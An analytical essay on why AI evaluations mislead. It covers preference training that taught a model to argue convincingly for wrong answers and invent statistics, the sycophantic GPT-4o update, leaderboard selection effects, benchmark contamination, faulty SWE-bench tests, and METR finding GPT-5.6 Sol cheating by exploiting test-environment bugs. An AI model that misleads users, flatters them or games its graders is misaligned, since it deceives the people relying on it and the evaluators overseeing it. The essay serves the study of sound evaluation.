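Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and in one case the model invented statistics that a reader gave as the reason for agreeing. The model's incorrect programs became harder to read, but more of them passed all the evaluators' tests.

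Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The training software had cut each story to under 500 tokens, so in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models had not seen the story at all. The model therefore had no way to learn the right answers and could only improve by arguing better.

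They repeated the training for one of the three cases, the story questions with the general reward, using the full stories and a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the human study, and they largely left the programming experiment alone. About a third of its prompts were also cut, compared with nearly all of the story prompts. In a longer version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

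In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies cut long texts in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, since few people can read a 5,000-token story in three minutes. But a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about, so the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary preference training. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training improves accuracy when the reward can measure it, and otherwise improves persuasiveness.

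*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference training. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test where it advised on products, it also used four kinds of misleading language more often: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The result fits the view that more pleasing answers can be less truthful, but it comes from one training set-up and doesn't show that persuasive answers are generally less accurate.

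### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had reason to do so because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

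The usual checks before release did not catch the problem. Scores on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

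This is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment that approval can mislead a developer, because it happened in a product with very many users. However, the feedback came from users rather than hired raters, a difference Fluri and colleagues consider important. Users may be asking about their own lives or opinions, which could give them more reason than hired raters to enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI did not publish figures that separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

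OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. A good test has to distinguish agreement from courtesy, because a model can be polite without accepting a false premise. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking questions with known answers while varying the opinion the user claims to hold. If the model's answer changes with that opinion, the model is being sycophantic.

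### Voting on whole models

Public leaderboards use votes in much the same way. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project and whose operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If model i has strength π_i, then

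P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Writing each strength as π = e^r turns this into the formula for the reward model. The arena gives each language model a single score, just as a reward model scores each answer, and the voters can have the same biases as hired raters.

Voting avoids some weaknesses of fixed tests because visitors keep bringing new questions and can ask for things that have no answer key, such as a story or advice. Developers, journalists and investors came to follow the ratings closely, which gave companies a reason to aim for a high rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distorted the results. The study analysed data from 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

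"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the rating of the one they chose. The paper identified 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

### The best of 27

Publishing only the highest of many variants' ratings raises the score even when all the variants are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so it is usually somewhat above or below the variant's true rating. If these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of being rated more than 20 points too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one is rated that much too high is 1 − 0.97725^27, or about 46%.

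The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. A company that publishes only the best of 27 results can therefore expect to gain about 20 points without improving anything. Publishing the best of 10 would add about 15 points, and the better of 2 about 6.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a lightly tested model's rating. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with margins of error of roughly 20 points each, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if those are the usual 95% margins. Four other models ranked between the two copies. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places where many models have similar ratings.

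LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two scores are within each other's margins of error, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but the gain from selection comes from this noise. It argues more convincingly that the gain doesn't last, because new votes arrive after a model's release. If a variant enters with 2,000 votes that put it 20 points too high, another 2,000 unbiased votes should reduce the excess to about 10 points, and another 18,000 to about 2. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

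Singh and colleagues' simulation produced far larger gains. Their text gives two figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread in the variants' ability arbitrarily rather than from arena data. According to The Decoder, the critics answer that treating all variants as equal is unrealistic, since they often differ in ability. When the Cohere team entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059.

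If the variants differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose both the true ratings and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 should score about 28 points above average. About half of that lead is luck, which later votes will remove, and the rest is a true advantage. LMArena says a benchmark should help a company find its best model. But the advantage is in winning votes, and a company could get it with a variant that reasons better or with one that writes longer and more cheerful answers.

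### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on the arena's leaderboard was not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, added the public version to the leaderboard, and changed their rules. Surge AI reports that when asked what time it was, the arena version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but avoided the question.

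Surge AI also checked 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected from random votes if each was a choice between two answers. However, Surge AI is a vendor with an interest in the matter, and the figure depends entirely on its own judgement. The Maverick case is better evidence because the arena's operators confirmed the central fact.

### Learning from the arena's data

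A company can also gain by studying the arena's prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models. The shares differed partly because the site selected some models more often than others. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%.

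LMArena disputed one of these figures, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count open-weight and fully open-source models separately. Together, those two groups come to 38.6%.

To estimate how much arena data helps, the Cohere team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy received the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data coming from the arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

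| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains in the arena did not carry over to general ability. LMArena responds that no human voted in this experiment, so the experiment can't show how a real arena rating would change. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results had matched arena rankings closely (98.6%). But that figure is for models in general, and the match may be weaker for a model trained on arena conversations.

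MMLU is also a narrow measure of what else changed. Fine-tuning on conversations was unlikely to teach a model more law or chemistry, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure whether its explanations became clearer. The experiment still shows that an arena-style score can rise substantially while a model's exam knowledge stays the same. Some of the gain may come from training on prompts that users later repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

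### Separating style from content

The operators have tried to remove the effect of style from the ratings. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published in August 2024, they ask why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did so well and why Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. The standard way to make such an adjustment is to add a term to the formula:

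P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b × style difference))

The style difference might be how much longer A's answer is, and the votes determine b. If voters often choose the longer answer regardless of which model wrote it, b will be large, and length will no longer raise a model's rating. Adjusting for length and markdown (formatting such as headings, lists and bold type) changed the ranking, and the operators concluded that style had a strong effect on it.

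In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added controls for emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models were more expressive than older ones. Scale AI's rival leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and also loading time, which isn't part of the answer, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

These adjustments can remove too much or too little, and the adjusted ratings still record what voters preferred. An answer may be longer because it explains more, in which case adjusting for length removes credit the model deserved. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may also go together with better answers. The formula can remove too little because it corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Unwarranted confidence is harder to measure than length because identifying it requires knowing whether the answer is right.

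### The arena's rules in 2026

After the criticism, LMArena promised to state publicly that any company may test several variants. It also said it would mark a model's rating as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. That rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants. LMArena did not agree to publish the scores of rejected variants, which was one of the critics' main demands.

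The rules on choosing models for contests have changed too. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, models with higher or more uncertain ratings appeared more often. The version updated on 30 April 2026 typically gives all public models an equal chance, but still allows new and leading ones to be chosen more often. It also commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

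Arena reweights the votes so that appearing more often doesn't by itself raise a model's rating. But a company still learns more when its models appear more often, and the 2026 rules still let Arena share conversations with companies testing unreleased models to help improve them. Arena has also expanded beyond plain conversation, and by October 2026 its *Leaderboard Changelog* listed separate rankings for web development, images and agents. Visitors who ask for a web page can at least test whether its buttons work.

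### Pleasing users as a skill

Much of the style that voters reward is useful. Students are right to prefer a good teacher to a bad one who knows the same facts. A clear layout helps a reader find the relevant step, and a patient tone may keep them reading. Some requests, such as a wedding toast or a more tactful version of an email, have no correct answer apart from what the user wants. A model that does these things well has an ability that examinations don't measure.

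Even critics of human ratings see some value in them. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings reflected most of the common kinds of error, and that some models scored well without sounding especially assertive. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues say that large-scale voting by users can provide a valuable signal if the organisers run it properly, and they propose ways to reform the arena.

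User votes are most useful when people can judge the result for themselves. Someone who asks for a toast knows whether they like it, and someone who asks for a program can run it. But a patient who asks about a drug dose usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so they mostly vote on how it sounds. People also vote within minutes of reading an answer, before they have acted on it, so a developer who trains on those votes never learns whether the advice worked.

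## How test scores rise without the ability they stand for

Tests with an answer key avoid the problem of voters who reward confident prose, but their scores can still rise for reasons other than ability. The model may have seen the questions, the questions may contain clues, the marking may be wrong, or the model may get marks without doing the task.

### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark on the web, other people copy parts of it into papers and tutorials, and developers later gather those pages as training text.

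Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items and always gets those right, and that its accuracy on the others is a. Then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model has memorised a share c of the test, and its true accuracy is a, its score will be too high by about c × (1 − a). With c at 25% and a at 60%, the observed score is 70%, 10 points too high. For a given c, the excess shrinks as true accuracy rises, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% gains only about 1 point from memorising the same quarter of the test. The formula is rough, because a model may half-remember an item, and the memorised items may be easier or harder than the rest.

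Contamination distorts comparisons less if it affects all the models. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 50% that have each memorised a quarter of the items will score 70% and 62.5%. The order is still right, though the gap is smaller. But if only the weaker model was trained on the test, it scores higher than the other once it has memorised more than 20% of the items.

A test question that appears only once on the web may have little effect on a model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes training dozens of small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of competition problems. Scores improved sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the figure of 100 probably doesn't apply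 to current assistants, which may need fewer copies.

### Searching for copied text

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. The tester cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looks for the same runs in the training text. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. But most developers keep their training data private, and the search misses reworded questions.

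In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such searches miss. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They then used a language model to judge the closest matches.

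The researchers found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then tried the filters that developers had described for models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in one of Olmo's training sets. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

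Testers who lack the training data can search a model's output for copied text instead. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models write an existing public program from scratch, given its specification, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also appear in the original. That share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on no task for eight other models. Programmers who follow the same specification will write some identical lines, but that can hardly explain Fable 5's highest share, 98%.

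### Signs of familiarity

A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so testers can look for unusually high probabilities on test questions. The Min-K% method examines only the least probable tokens in a passage, because a model that has memorised the passage will give fairly high probabilities even to its unusual words. Benchmark authors can also put a unique random string, called a canary, in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, its developers trained it on those files.

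A tester can hide one option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks.

Checks like these can miss contamination. Xiao and Cheng (2026) point out in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that reinforcement learning after pretraining can hide the signs, and that developers can deliberately evade detection. Evidence that a model was exposed to test material also doesn't show how many points the exposure added to its score.

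### Writing a twin of the test

Researchers can measure the added points by writing a new test that closely matches the old one and giving models both. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model. The team matched the new test, GSM1k, to GSM8K in the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers.

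They also used human annotators to check whether the new test matched the old one. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble those in GSM8k, than on GSM8k itself. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size. But the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems.

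Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not the training data included them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula for contamination also supports this explanation, since memorising a quarter of a test adds almost nothing to the score of a model that can already solve 95% of it. A small drop is therefore good evidence that a model can solve the problems, but only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them.

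The team also compared each model's drop in score with the probability it gave to the text of GSM8K, and found only a moderate rank correlation of 0.36. One of the largest drops came from a model that gave the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models' scores hardly dropped even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suspect that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model did best on it.

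### Does contamination change the rankings?

Xiao and Cheng extended the comparison to 47 public models and four benchmarks, using existing results on original, reworded and newly written questions. A model that knows the material should do about equally well on an original question and a reworded one, while a model that has memorised the original should do better on the original. To check this, they analysed copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After an adjustment, those copies scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording. Copies trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

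The adjustment was necessary because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Without a clean model for comparison, that drop would have looked like contamination.

The 47 models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded questions as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 with newly written questions. In a simulation, the rankings changed little until half the models' scores were inflated by about 16 extra points. Most real differences were far smaller, though the difference for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat was 16.4 points on GSM8K. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination had raised scores fairly evenly.

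This is reassuring if you want to know which of two models is better, but not if you need to know how often a model will be wrong. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that suspicious gains are widespread but uneven, so two similar scores may deserve different amounts of trust. The overlaps in *E2E-SWE* suggest that memorisation varied between models in 2026 too, at least for public code.

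### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a test score by training on questions of the same type, without using any from the test itself. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of mystery stories, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. They call this *shallow generalisation*, an improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

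Olmo was close to guessing on TrueDetective and may not have been able to show a moderate improvement there, which weakens the comparison. In programming, by contrast, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on unused MBPP items from 46% to 54%, and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%.

The researchers then tried a more realistic amount, including four new versions of each practice item among 10,000 training examples. In three models, accuracy on unused MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training without the new versions. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

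It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One duplicate of an MBPP problem is a function that flattens a nested list, and someone who learns from it has learned to flatten nested lists. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to train models on every common task. If developers succeeded, it might not matter to users whether a model could manage unfamiliar tasks. But people usually use a benchmark score as evidence for a broader claim, such as that a model reasons well, and specialised practice weakens that evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second test of the same ability, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If only the score on the target benchmark improves, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark.

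### Clues in the questions

Some test questions contain clues that let a model answer correctly even if it can't do the task. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build one such dataset, SNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a caption and asked them to write a sentence of each kind.

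Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers had fallen into habits. For example, they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" when they needed a contradiction. The task is to compare two sentences, but a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI items, compared with about 33% for guessing.

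Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested another clue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In ordinary inference data, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. They wrote items where this rule fails. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading model, did well on the ordinary test but scored far below chance on most of the items where the rule failed. Adding similar items to its training data largely fixed the problem.

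Both studies suggest ways to check a benchmark. Test designers can delete the part of each question that should be needed to answer it and see whether models still do better than guessing. They can also include items where a suspected clue points to the wrong answer. New questions need these checks as much as old ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* reports that some of its own generated questions may have answer options that follow a pattern, which would help a model guess the missing one.

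### Faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified

Code benchmarks use programs to grade answers, and those programs can be wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before programmers resolved the issue, but not the tests used for grading. It passes if its change makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. Many of the original items were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability.

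OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that even this set had serious faults. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found that 82 of them (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. In 49 of these, the tests required a detail of the original fix that the issue didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, so an equally good solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the issue had not requested. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that o3 found hard.

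Tests that reject correct work lower scores, but they also favor models that have seen the original fix. If 82 of the 500 problems can't be solved from the issue and the code alone, a capable model with no other information should reach at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in problems where remembering the original fix helps.

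OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. GPT-5 had the solution and could have revealed too much of it in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of a typical score came from memory.

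Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide some evidence that coding scores depend partly on how familiar the code looks. They changed names in each project (`QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`), reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote the code near the bug, while keeping the project working as before. The share of problems solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, mostly small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

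To test whether unfamiliar names simply make code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to issues that programmers had raised after the models' release. The models solved about as many of these as they did without the changes, although they took more steps. This suggests that much of the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar clues. The remaining score may still partly reflect memorisation, since a model could recognise a well-known fix under different names.

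### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

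An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Most types of flaw, such as overly strict tests and instructions that left out requirements, had also appeared in the earlier audit. The engineers also often found tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label they chose most often.

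If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all of the sound 70%. That minimum is 28% with the lower count of broken tasks and 42% with the higher. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. Others may come from skilful guesses about what the hidden tests required, or from exposure to the original code. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it is hard to say how much of the 57-point rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was progress in programming. Still, if 30% of the tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 points of the rise, so at least 27 points must have come from sound tasks.

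OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But its audits discredited two benchmarks that it had itself promoted. It also published examples from SWE-bench Verified that other programmers can check.

### Exploiting the scorer

A grading program checks only the result it was built to check, so a model that finds a weakness in the program can earn points without doing the task. Training on checkable answers may encourage this, because rewarding passed tests reinforces any method that passes them.

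METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes at a given success rate, here 50%. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

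The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. The second column of the table shows the effect on an invented test of 100 tasks, where a model solves 50 properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20.

| Treatment of cheating | Score on the invented test | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
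| Count as success | 80% | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill, finding flaws in tests. Leaving those tasks out removed the most useful evidence, because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

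Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the scoring software out of the model's reach and reading records of what the model did. They can also state the rules more clearly, since METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Publishing the result under each way of counting, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much that choice changes the result.

### Private, refreshed and independent tests

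Keeping a test private prevents people from copying its questions onto the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes its rankings and some sample questions but not the test itself. Privacy is never complete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. The GSM1k team therefore held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. Outsiders are also less likely to find clues to the answers or faulty marking in a private test. Chen and colleagues could rewrite the SWE-bench projects only because the benchmark was public.

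Another approach is to keep replacing the questions, but this helps only if the new ones are new to the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on recently published text, cautions that a recent date is not enough to show this. A new page may repeat an old problem. Splitting a test by date has a similar weakness. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) compared 904 programming tasks from before June 2024 with 96 later ones and found a mean drop of 3.5% on the later tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but with only 96 later tasks the margin of error is about 10 points. Models released in 2026 may well have trained on text from after June 2024, so the later tasks may not have been new to them either. *DSEffi-Bench* presents the comparison as a check on its results, not as proof that the models hadn't memorised any tasks.

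Independent testers can prevent a developer from choosing the most flattering conditions. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, on the 484 problems that work reliably on its computers, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SWE-bench Pro and, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reproduced the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is useful evidence that OpenAI reported its score accurately, but CAIS used the same tasks, so its run would also have reproduced the effects of any broken ones.

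Evaluators can also be only partly independent of the companies whose models they test. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5.6 Sol properly, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Testing the right ability

A private, new and independently run test may still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for evidence that they measure what they claim to measure, known as construct validity. Of the articles they reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may already have seen.

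Only 16.0% gave any estimate of uncertainty or ran a statistical test to compare models. Even on a fairly large benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance.

Their review covers leading conferences up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks from companies. It also relied on the reviewers' judgement, and when two of them assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately. But the gaps are large enough that these limits probably don't change the overall conclusion.

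Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability precisely and try to measure nothing else. If a reasoning test also requires a difficult answer format, they should measure the ability to follow that format separately. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of the task, explain the limits of any reused material, and prepare for contamination by holding back some questions. They should use statistics to compare models and study the errors models make. If most errors in a reasoning test are formatting mistakes, the test is measuring the wrong skill. They should also explain why the score is evidence of the ability.

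Comparing a test with others can provide some of that evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. They should also be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities, which is *discriminant validity*. If scores on a supposed mathematics test correlated just as closely with scores on reading tests, the test might mainly measure reading.

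Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K. They approve of its careful construction but would add reworded questions, a canary string and a set of unpublished problems. They also suggest measuring how much reading comprehension and reasoning each contribute, since GSM8K's problems require both. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They say that treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general would need further justification.

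## How benchmarks saturate and what a saturated score shows

Even a well-made test becomes less informative as models improve, because no model can score above 100%. A benchmark is *saturated* when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates the best models, though it may still separate weaker ones. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five entries from October and November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in the same period, scored 22.7%.

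### Why scores flatten near the ceiling

Psychologists who design exams describe this flattening with an item-response curve. In its simplest form, someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the Elo formula on another scale, with the question as the opponent. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

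In the table below, a model's ability rises one unit at a time on a hypothetical test of 500 equally difficult questions. The last column shows each gain divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference between two scores typically varies by chance.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50.0% to 73.1% | 23.1 | 7.7 |
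| 1 to 2 | 73.1% to 88.1% | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 88.1% to 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% to 98.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

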